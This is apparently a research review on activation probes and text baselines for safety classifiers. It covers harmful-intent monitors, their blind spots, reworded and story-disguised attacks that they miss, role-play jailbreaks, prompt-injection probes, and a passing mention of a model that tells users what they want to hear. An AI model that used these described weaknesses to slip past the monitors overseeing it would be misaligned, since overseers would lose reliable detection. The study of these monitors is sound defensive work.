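The labels in these two comparisons describe a text, whereas *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) predicts a model's own decision. Mendi and Bent found that the probe's advantage depended on when they recorded the activations. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation among several people and decides at a given point whether to speak or stay silent. It can reason in writing before deciding or answer at once.

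Mendi and Bent's data contained a cue much like the one in AxBench. The moments that called for speaking came from constructed scenarios, while many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could have separated the two kinds of conversation without detecting any decision about whether to speak. So Mendi and Bent compared decisions only within one type of scenario at a time, and trained a TF-IDF classifier on the conversation text as a baseline.

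| Model and moment | Probe | TF-IDF on the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, before it reasons | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasoning model, after it reasons | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Model fine-tuned to answer at once, before it answers | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the reasoning starts, the probe scores 0.033 higher than the text baseline, which is within the reported uncertainty. Activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning give scores between 0.64 and 0.68, close to the text baseline. The score reaches 0.976 only at the end. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model forms its decision late in its reasoning. However, they sampled only four positions and 196 examples. They also found a modest signal before the reasoning when they used full conversations instead of the short reconstructed ones.

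The probe's lead at the end is hard to interpret because the TF-IDF classifier was given only the conversation, while the model had by then also written out its reasoning. A text classifier given that reasoning might predict the decision just as well. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at this position may simply recover what the model has just written. A fair text-only baseline would need all the text the model had processed by the time of measurement.

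For the model that answers at once, the probe and the word-count classifier both work from the same conversation, and the probe scores 0.376 higher. But the conversation determines this model's preferred answer, so the gap shows only that word counts poorly approximate a function that an eight-billion-parameter model has learned.

### Stronger text baselines

A word-count baseline can be weak because it has little training data. The text classifiers in Tsatsos's study learned from at most 450 prompts, and a word that never appears in training gets no weight. A probe has less to learn because the language model has already learned how words relate to each other. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe that beat the 500-example classifier by 0.07 would have been about level with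 the one trained on 5,000.

On other tasks, single words and word pairs miss part of the meaning. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.97 on sentiment for probes transferred between models, compared with 0.83 for TF-IDF. It attributes the gap to the way sentiment depends on how words combine, as in sarcasm or a negation that covers only part of a sentence.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows where in a model a probe's advantage over word counts arises. The task is to assign short descriptions to one of ten emotions, so chance accuracy is 10%. A TF-IDF classifier got 54.6% right. A probe on the model's token embeddings, the starting vectors that do not yet reflect the surrounding words, did no better, at 54.5%. A probe on layer 11 got 63.6%, and the nine extra points came from the model's processing of the words in context. A text reader also processes words in context,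 so it may recover some of those points, but this comparison does not show how many.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used several text baselines of different strengths on the same data. Four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 long stories, and another language model marked 23,355 main events in them. Events were labelled by whether they change something within a character, between characters or in the world around them, and one event can have several labels. At the end of each event, a probe predicted the labels of the next event or a later one.

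The text-only predictors used the story up to exactly the same point in the text as the activation probes. The two main ones used text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes to represent a passage. One embedded the whole story so far, and the other averaged the embeddings of its successive parts. The researchers fitted the same kind of linear classifier to these vectors as to the activations. They also tried an embedding of only the last three sentences, TF-IDF (weighted word counts), and the length of the story so far.

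The measure was average precision, which is high when the true cases rank near the top. A predictor that gives every case the same score has an average precision equal to the proportion of true cases, here between 0.43 and 0.47. The table shows the results for the next event, averaged over the three labels, using the best of the three embeddings for each model.

| Story written by | Probe | TF-IDF | Best embedding | Lead over TF-IDF | Lead over best embedding |
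|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.539 | 0.622 | 0.162 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.609 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.146 | 0.081 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.528 | 0.590 | 0.128 | 0.066 |

If TF-IDF were the only baseline, the activations would appear to improve the score by 0.10 to 0.16. Including the embeddings as baselines reduces that lead by about half for three of the models and by two-thirds for Qwen. In the planned comparison, which used only the two main embeddings, the probes led by 0.041 to 0.090.

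In all four models, the probes also beat the constant predictor for at least the next four events. Beyond the next event, however, they did not reliably beat both main embeddings. A story's characters and unresolved conflicts already limit what is likely to happen, and a reader can see this from the text. Without a text-only baseline, researchers could have taken these longer-range predictions as evidence that the models plan several events ahead.

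Jung and colleagues say that the probes' remaining lead holds for these text representations and these linear classifiers, and does not establish that the text lacks the same information. By the argument about fixed models above, it cannot, because every story in the study had the same prompt.

The comparison is also stronger when it includes several text baselines and counts only the probe's margin over the best of them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) does this with 784 factual questions that a small model may answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. The probe uses the activations at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. The four baselines are TF-IDF, numerical features of the question, those features plus the subject area, and all of these plus a human label for how hard the question should be. The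 last baseline is a strict one because the human label adds information beyond the text.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted whether the answer would be correct about as well as the best baseline did, leading it by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and trailing it by 2.5 points on obscure ones. Probes did better at separating refusals from wrong answers, with a lead of 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the lead was 2.2 points, within the variation between test splits.

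Kazei also points out that such margins favour the probe, because its score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers. The probe would come out slightly ahead even if the activations contributed nothing, so leads of one or two points mean little. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B had a larger lead on balanced samples from two public sets of trivia questions, predicting correct answers 21 to 25 points better than the best baseline. This fits the earlier observation that few general rules predict which facts a model has memorised.

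### What equal and unequal scores leave open

A probe and a word-count classifier can get the same score while making different predictions, so equal scores alone do not show that the probe is counting words. Suppose both classify 90 of 100 requests correctly. They may fail on the same ten requests, or each may fail on a different ten, in which case they disagree on 20. When Xu and Gao compare a judge model with a simple predictor, they therefore report gains (cases only the judge gets right) separately from losses (cases only the predictor gets right). The difference in accuracy is gains minus losses, so it can be zero even when there are many of both.

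Even if a word-count classifier and a probe agreed on every example, this would not show whether the probe detects a concept or only the words that usually signal it, since the two can occur together throughout a test. In AxBench, the bag of words and the SAE feature could be nearly tied whether the feature represents the concept or responds to a few typical words. The same question arose about natural language inference. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses whether models trained on both sentences use the correlations that hypothesis-only classifiers find, and the proposal to test this with altered inputs.

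A word-count classifier's failure is just as easy to overinterpret, as Feng and colleagues showed for hypothesis-only models. In one of their examples, the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". A hypothesis-only model wrongly answered that the premise entails the hypothesis. When it also received the single word "camera", it correctly answered that the two contradict each other. In similar training examples, children facing a camera are smiling, so "camera" with "crying" indicates a contradiction.

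The cue in that example is a combination of two words, so a classifier that adds up separate word weights cannot represent it. A probe on activations might well detect it, and would then beat the word-count classifier by using a more complicated shortcut. The margins of 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest could have the same explanation, and the drop on OR-Bench suggests that they came partly from regularities particular to XSTest.

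Dataset designers ran into this limit with SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose answer options were selected so that a group of simple classifiers would fail. Feng and colleagues note that BERT, a much stronger model with access to the full input, then solved the dataset easily. A concept or harm benchmark that keeps only the examples that word-count classifiers get wrong could be just as easy for a model that reads the text.

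## What can be learned when every method scores near the maximum

Some benchmarks leave almost no room for any method to improve. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of harmful-intent detection that tested whether probes built on SAE features generalize better to new data than ordinary probes do. A linear probe scored almost perfectly, even on data from new sources.

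### A harmful-intent test with almost no headroom

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing whether models refuse, with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Smith and colleagues disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. One jailbreak asked the model to play a character in a television show. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful by placing a harmful request inside a harmless task, such as counting the words in the request.

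The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, as well as jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not occur in training, such as repeating the request in capitals. The linear probe used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

| Data | Examples | Linear probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,046 | 1.0 |
| Validation | 1,014 | 1.0 |
| Out-of-distribution | 3,850 | 0.999 |

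The SAE probes did worse. A probe on the single best SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and did almost perfectly on new data of the same kind, but distinctly worse out of distribution. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. With the original SAEs, these probes scored 0.048 lower out of distribution than probes on the real activations, so the SAEs had discarded information that the ordinary probe used.

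If a method fails a task that a linear probe solves easily, the method has a problem, even if the task leaves little room to score higher than the probe. But such a task can't rank the methods that pass.

Smith and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so we don't know how close to 0.999 a classifier without activations could have come. A competent text reader should do well, because the prompt makes clear whether the user wants words counted or help with something harmful. A classifier based on word frequencies might also do better than expected, because the researchers added jailbreaks to harmful requests and used the word-counting task only to make harmless ones, so the added text indicated the label in training. The test used new jailbreaks, but a classifier might still have recognised the general style of role-play jailbreaks.

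The researchers removed some cues. While looking at the SAE features that best separated the two classes, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Some Alpaca prompts were questions, but all the harmful examples were instructions. They found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formatting uniform before running the experiments. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. The cleaning probably also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the same cues and generalised less well.

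A classifier can score near the maximum from punctuation alone. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that every prompt in AdvBench, another common set of harmful requests, ended in a full stop, while almost no prompt in a cleaned version of Alpaca ended in punctuation. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from every prompt before fitting any probes.

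*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that the DeepMind study lacks. It compares probes trained on 15 chat models with text classifiers trained on the same examples. One test set came from the same sources as the training data. The other contained 2,248 prompts, reworded so that harmful requests looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. The table gives medians over the models for classifiers with 2,000 training examples per class, and also includes Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe text. The last column gives the share of harmful reworded prompts that each method catches when its threshold allows as many false alarms as the chat model's own refusals cause.

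| Method | Input | AUROC, same sources | AUROC, reworded | Caught, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, end of the user's request | Activations | at least 0.998 | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Logistic regression on text embeddings | Text | 0.98–0.99 | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| TF-IDF | Text | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 1.000 | 0.811 | 39.5% |

On the ordinary test set, even word counts scored only 0.02 to 0.04 below the maximum. On the reworded prompts, the probe clearly beat word counts but was about level with the embedding classifier. Activations had a clear advantage only on harmful requests framed with a persuasive argument, where the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, a lead that held for all 15 models. A benchmark without reworded prompts would not have shown either result.

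### Small differences near 1.0

A short calculation shows how strongly AUROC compresses differences near the top of its scale. Suppose the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the means are *d* standard deviations apart. If we subtract a random negative example's score from a random positive one's, the result is also normal, with a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2 in the same units. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

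$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad d=\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The same model predicts the share of positives a detector catches at a given false-positive rate, which is the share of negatives it wrongly flags. A threshold that flags 1% of negatives lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so the detector catches a share Φ(*d* − 2.33) of the positives.

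| AUROC | Separation *d* | Positives caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 98% |

Raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about 0.5 standard deviations of separation. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 1.1, although the increase in AUROC is only 0.009.

But a larger separation does not always mean better detection of harm. In the comparison by Mishra and colleagues, the probe's AUROC of 0.998 on the ordinary prompts corresponds to a separation of 4.07, and TF-IDF's AUROC of about 0.97 corresponds to 2.66, which gives the probe a lead of 1.4 standard deviations. The near-maximum scores obscured this real difference, but on the reworded prompts the lead is only 0.3. The probe may simply have been better at telling the source datasets apart.

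Differences near the maximum are also hard to measure because errors are rare. Suppose a detector ranks a small share of the harmful prompts below every harmless one and ranks the rest above every harmless one. Its AUROC is then the share of harmful prompts it ranks correctly, so a detector that scores 0.998 fails on two harmful prompts in a thousand, and one that scores 0.999 fails on one.

A and B are easiest to tell apart when we test both on the same prompts and A fails on every prompt that B fails on. They then disagree on one harmful prompt in a thousand, always in B's favour. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all the disagreements favour the same method would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, for five disagreements and about 0.03 for six. We therefore need at least six disagreements to meet the usual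 5% standard, which takes about 6,000 harmful prompts. For methods that score 0.90 and 0.95, the same reasoning gives 120 prompts.

If the two methods' failures are unrelated, we need more. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of harmful prompts is roughly

$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

This gives about 430 examples to distinguish a score of 0.90 from 0.95, and about 23,500 to distinguish 0.998 from 0.999. The DeepMind study's out-of-distribution set has 3,850 prompts across both classes, which is plenty to distinguish 0.999 from 0.97, a score a word-count classifier might have reached, but too few to distinguish 0.999 reliably from 0.998.

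A perfect score is uncertain for the same reason. If half of the study's 1,014 validation prompts were harmful, a detector of this simple kind with a true AUROC of 0.994 would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on them. Labels can also be wrong. If one in 500 of the prompts labelled harmful is really harmless, a perfect detector will rank it among the harmless prompts, and the detector's expected AUROC will be 0.999. A score above that could mean that a method has learned the labelling mistakes.

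### Detection at a low false-positive rate

A monitor that checks millions of mostly harmless requests is useful only if it raises few false alarms. AUROC is a poor measure of such a monitor because it averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so false-positive rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the score.

Suppose one detector scores 2% of harmless prompts above every harmful prompt and ranks everything else correctly. Its AUROC is 0.98, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches no harmful prompts. Another detector scores 2% of harmful prompts below every harmless prompt and ranks everything else correctly. Its AUROC is also 0.98, but it catches 98% of harmful prompts at the same false-positive rate.

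*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, April 2026) shows how large the effect can be in practice. Its probes monitor conversations for help with biological or chemical weapons while the model is still writing. Earlier probes of this kind gave most weight to the highest-scoring stretch of text, so a few technical terms in a harmless conversation could raise an alarm. The new probes average the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, and their training penalised scores that varied sharply within harmless conversations.

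On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.974, and the new one reached 0.982. At a 1% false-positive rate, the new probe caught 35.55% more harmful conversations. If the scores followed the equal normal distributions described above, this rise in AUROC would have increased detection by only about 12%. The new method seems to have helped most with the few highest-scoring harmless conversations, which it was designed to do.

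Llorente-Saguer found a similar pattern with two ways of fitting a linear probe on 12 small models. Their mean AUROCs were 0.975 and 0.982, but at a 1% false-positive rate they caught 70.6% and 79.7% of harmful prompts. ShieldGemma, a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier that takes the text as input, had an AUROC of 0.939 and caught only 30.4%. Two other text classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, caught 93.2% and 99.6%, more than either probe. The stricter measure revealed large differences between methods with similar AUROCs, but the methods that used activations did not do best on it.

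The detection rate at a single false-positive rate is noisy. With 250 harmless test prompts, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the two or three prompts with the highest scores. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses log-space AUROC, which averages the detection rate over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

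He and colleagues adopted this measure, log-space AUROC, and it sometimes changed the order of the methods. On six datasets of general high-stakes conversations, the probes' ordinary AUROCs were close together, a result He and colleagues attribute to ceiling effects. With Llama-3.1-8B, their own probe came first by 0.0017 in ordinary AUROC. In log-space AUROC, it averaged 66.5% on the same datasets, while a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily averaged 69.7%.

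They also fine-tuned language models to classify the conversations as text. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same as their probe on biology (82.4% against 82.2%), much lower on chemistry (66.4% against 76.3%) and higher on the general datasets (74.0% against 66.5%). The chemistry result shows that a probe can outperform a strong text classifier even when the label describes the text.

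### SAE probes against stronger probes

The DeepMind study tested SAE probes on one task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 classification datasets, many of them much harder than that task. In one, the goal is to predict whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. For each dataset, the researchers chose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe by validation score. They then added SAE probes to the candidates, chose again, and checked whether the test score of the chosen method improved. The test data played no part in the choice, so an SAE probe could not be selected because of a lucky test score.

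With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes did not improve the average score when training data were scarce or one class was rare. They also did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse on data unlike the training set. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 in French translations of the same sentences.

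How well SAE probes compared with ordinary probes depended on the strength of the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token of a prompt beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token and the ordinary probes still had only the last one, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that could also use every token. In a post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write that promising SAE results repeatedly misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

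All of these baselines use activations, so the study compares ways of using a model's internals and doesn't test whether a task needs them. At least one dataset, for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, had an obvious text cue. ChatGPT's texts ended more often in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space, which a count of final characters could have shown without a model. A single SAE feature that responds mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82 on this task. The researchers also found the cue by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active.

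### What a strong baseline implies

The DeepMind study led to a public exchange between Neel Nanda, one of its authors, and interpretability researcher Sam Marks. Marks argued that the experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thought the results were more informative about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs, and that there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help on this task. He was also disappointed that researchers chose few applications where interpretability had a realistic chance of being more useful than other methods.

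Nanda replied that the probing result was only one of several reasons for his lower opinion of SAEs. Other attempts to apply them had failed, and the successes seemed narrow and contrived. But he defended the task, arguing that if SAEs are to be justified by their practical usefulness, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted slightly worse scores than a linear probe's, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had missed the right concepts, or that harmful intent is not a single concept inside the model. He agreed that researchers could choose much better tasks and asked for suggestions.

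Marks then set out two conclusions a researcher should draw when a new baseline matches an SAE method. First, the task was less impressive than it seemed, so the SAE's success on it is weaker evidence for SAEs. Second, tasks on which interpretability beats other methods are rarer than people had thought, which makes the whole field less important. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. Nobody needed to look inside a model if a plain search through the training data does well at finding its hidden objective, or if deleting gendered words does well at removing gender bias from a classifier. But when a linear probe finds the same dataset flaw as an SAE, the result may still be evidence for interpretability, though not for SAEs in particular.

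Marks added that a linear probe usually belongs with the non-interpretability baselines. Researchers who use it only as a classifier and ignore the direction it finds learn no more about the model than they would from any other classifier. By that standard, the linear probe that performed best in the DeepMind study was not an interpretability method. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the study, said that he too had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

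Nanda's standard and Marks's measure different things. Detecting harmful intent matters in practice, but the intent is usually plain from the prompt, so we may learn nothing from even an excellent detector that we couldn't learn from the text. But a task where only the activations help may be too artificial for anyone to care about. Marks later suggested looking for important tasks where researchers cannot easily collect examples that isolate the behaviour they want to detect. One such task is distinguishing a model that tells people what it believes from one that tells them what they already think. If the two give the same answers on all the available data, no classifier trained on those answers can separate them, though someone who understood the model's internal features might be able to.

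### Probes as cheap classifiers

A probe can be worth using even if it adds no information, because the model has already computed the activations it uses. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of answering. In their tests on requests about biological weapons, linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. They put a probe's cost at 0.1% of the main model's, but only as an illustration, because the true figure depends on confidential details.

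They also used a probe to decide which requests a more expensive classifier should check. If the probe costs *c*₁ per request, the second classifier costs *c*₂, and the probe passes on a share *f* of harmless requests, the average cost is

$$c_1+f\,c_2$$

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and passes 5% of requests to a second classifier as large as the main model, the total is 5.1% of the main model's compute, compared with 100% for running the second classifier on every request. Cunningham and colleagues report cutting compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. However, the attackers whose prompts they used were trying to defeat other classifiers, so a probe might do worse against attackers who target it.

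*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on this work when it deployed such probes. The best probes performed comparably to prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error rates show that this task is far from saturated. The overall error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

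| Classifier | Overall error | Harmless security questions flagged | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed when disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 2.04% | 14.09% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 3.71% | 25.50% | 55.41% | 41.76% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 6.71% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 6.18% | 11.41% | 99.13% | 47.56% |

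The simple linear probe missed almost every attack in the very long prompts, because it averages across the prompt and the short request is lost among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The selected probe avoids this by scoring windows of ten tokens and taking the highest score. The results here are far enough below the maximum to show what each method is good at. Compared with Flash, the selected probe raises fewer false alarms on security questions but misses twice as many attacks disguised as stories.

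Kramár and colleagues also combined the two by sending only uncertain requests to Flash. This had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar small gain, which they attribute to the two classifiers making different mistakes.

If the argument for using a probe is that it needs little compute, the right comparison is a text-only classifier that also needs little. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* includes a word-count classifier, which did significantly worse than the study's best probe on new datasets. A classifier built on text embeddings is a stronger choice, since it needs only one pass through a separate embedding model. On the reworded prompts of Mishra and colleagues, such a classifier caught about as many harmful requests as the linear probe did.

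## Experiments that remove or swap the telltale words and formats

A probe that scores the same as a word-count classifier may still rely on something other than words. Researchers can test this more directly by changing only the suspected cue and checking whether the probe's answer changes.

### Harmless requests in the wording of harmful ones

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on probes for malicious requests. The probes were support vector machines, another kind of simple classifier, trained on last-layer activations at the prompt's final token. Each training set combined one collection of malicious prompts with one collection of harmless ones. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two collections was above 98% for every combination.

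They gave the same splits to Naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates how common each word or short word sequence is in each class and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, scored 94% to 98%.

The probes did much worse on new collections. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca and one of two sets of malicious questions, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes then correctly labelled 79% to 95% of Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, but at most 31% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. They labelled most of the new prompts harmless, malicious or not. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, they flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly as malicious.

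Six of those nine cases involve ForbiddenQuestions, and grammar may be part of the reason. That set consists of questions, while HarmBench and most of Alpaca consist of instructions. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could have learned to treat instructions as harmless.

To test the cue directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts. The correct label for both versions is harmless. The table shows accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

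| Model | Malicious set | Original test | Harmless words, same frame | Harmless words, new frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

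Across all the combinations Wang and colleagues tried, accuracy was 60 to 90 points lower on the cleaned prompts than on the originals. In a separate test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarming prompts. They conclude that the probes had learned typical instruction phrasing and trigger words rather than harmfulness.

A probe that responded only to harmful meaning would have classified the cleaned prompts as harmless, so the experiment shows that the frame has a large influence, though not that the content has none. Little in the training data would have taught the probes to ignore the frame, because harmful content and the malicious collection's phrasing nearly always appeared together.

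Some of the cleaned prompts were probably also near-copies of training prompts. HarmBench's standard set has 200 prompts, so a held-out fifth would contain 40, and no whole number of prompts out of 40 equals 36.5%. The cleaned test must have included prompts beyond the held-out ones. In those cases, the probe was trained to flag a sentence and then tested on almost the same sentence with the opposite label.

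The recovery in accuracy after paraphrasing is also ambiguous. These probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, including most of HarmBench when they had not trained on it, so they might have labelled the paraphrased prompts harmless because the wording was unfamiliar. A useful control would be to paraphrase the harmful originals too. If the probes also labelled those harmless, their high accuracy on harmless paraphrases would be little evidence that they could detect harmless content.

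Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious. The models answered correctly on 96.5% to 100% of Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. But these were the original prompts, which Naive Bayes also classifies well. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a post about classifiers for malicious prompts, found the opposite on its own data, where prompting a model did worse in every category than classifying its activations.

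### Rankings and thresholds

Each cleaned set contains only harmless prompts, so accuracy on it is the share of prompts the probe scores below its threshold. It doesn't measure whether the probe still scores the harmful originals higher than their cleaned versions.

Suppose the activations contain one number for the frame and one for the content. The frame number is +2 for the malicious collection's phrasing and −2 for anything else, and the content number is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. In training, the two always have the same sign, so many choices of weights separate the classes equally well. The usual penalty on large weights then favours weights proportional to the size of the numbers, which gives the frame twice the weight of the content.

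| Prompt | Frame | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, original frame | +2 | +1 | 5 |
| Harmless, same frame | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| Harmful, new frame | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Harmless, new frame | −2 | −1 | −5 |

This probe flags every cleaned prompt at a threshold of zero, so its accuracy on them is 0%. But every harmful original scores higher than every cleaned prompt, so the AUROC is 1.0 and a threshold of 4 would separate the two groups perfectly. The same probe would miss harmful requests in a new frame.

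A transformation that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change AUROC, but it can change the error rate at a fixed threshold, as Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. Thresholds often fail for this reason, as Tsatsos's did between XSTest and OR-Bench. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a similar effect from model updates. Refitting a probe after an update typically changed its AUROC by no more than 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-positive rate.

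But the threshold can't explain all of Wang and colleagues' results. For Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts. The flagged Dolly prompts therefore scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC between the two sets is at most 0.898 and could be much lower.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) measured both the ranking and the threshold on 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and similar phrasing, but one asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. For example, analysing malware during an authorised investigation and deploying it involve much the same vocabulary. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each pair by hand.

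Each of the five models had its own probe, which scored activations along the direction from the average Alpaca prompt to the average AdvBench prompt. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench and then left it unchanged. AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on other AdvBench prompts and the safe XSTest prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main cohort of 70 pairs. On those pairs, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 for Llama 3.1 8B.

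The harmful request scored above its own partner in about 83% to 93% of pairs. The AUROC is lower because it also compares requests from different pairs, and a harmless request on one topic can score higher than a harmful request on another. When this happens, no single threshold works well for all topics.

Schwarz also chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%, compared with at least 34% for the original thresholds. The new thresholds reduced the errors, but the probes were also worse at ranking the prompts in these pairs. Text classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts did worse on the pairs too, so this kind of failure is not limited to activations.

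*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a similar gap between ranking and decisions. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or tool output. The researchers compared each attack with a clean twin, the same tool output without the injected instruction. On applications that were not in the training data, a standard probe separated attacks from their twins with an AUROC of 0.87, but at its default threshold it flagged 80% of the clean twins.

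### Deleting the predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper, removed the words that best predicted the label. This lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models. The paper attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on surface cues. But a detector with no information left would score about 0.5, so an AUROC below 0.10 needs a different explanation.

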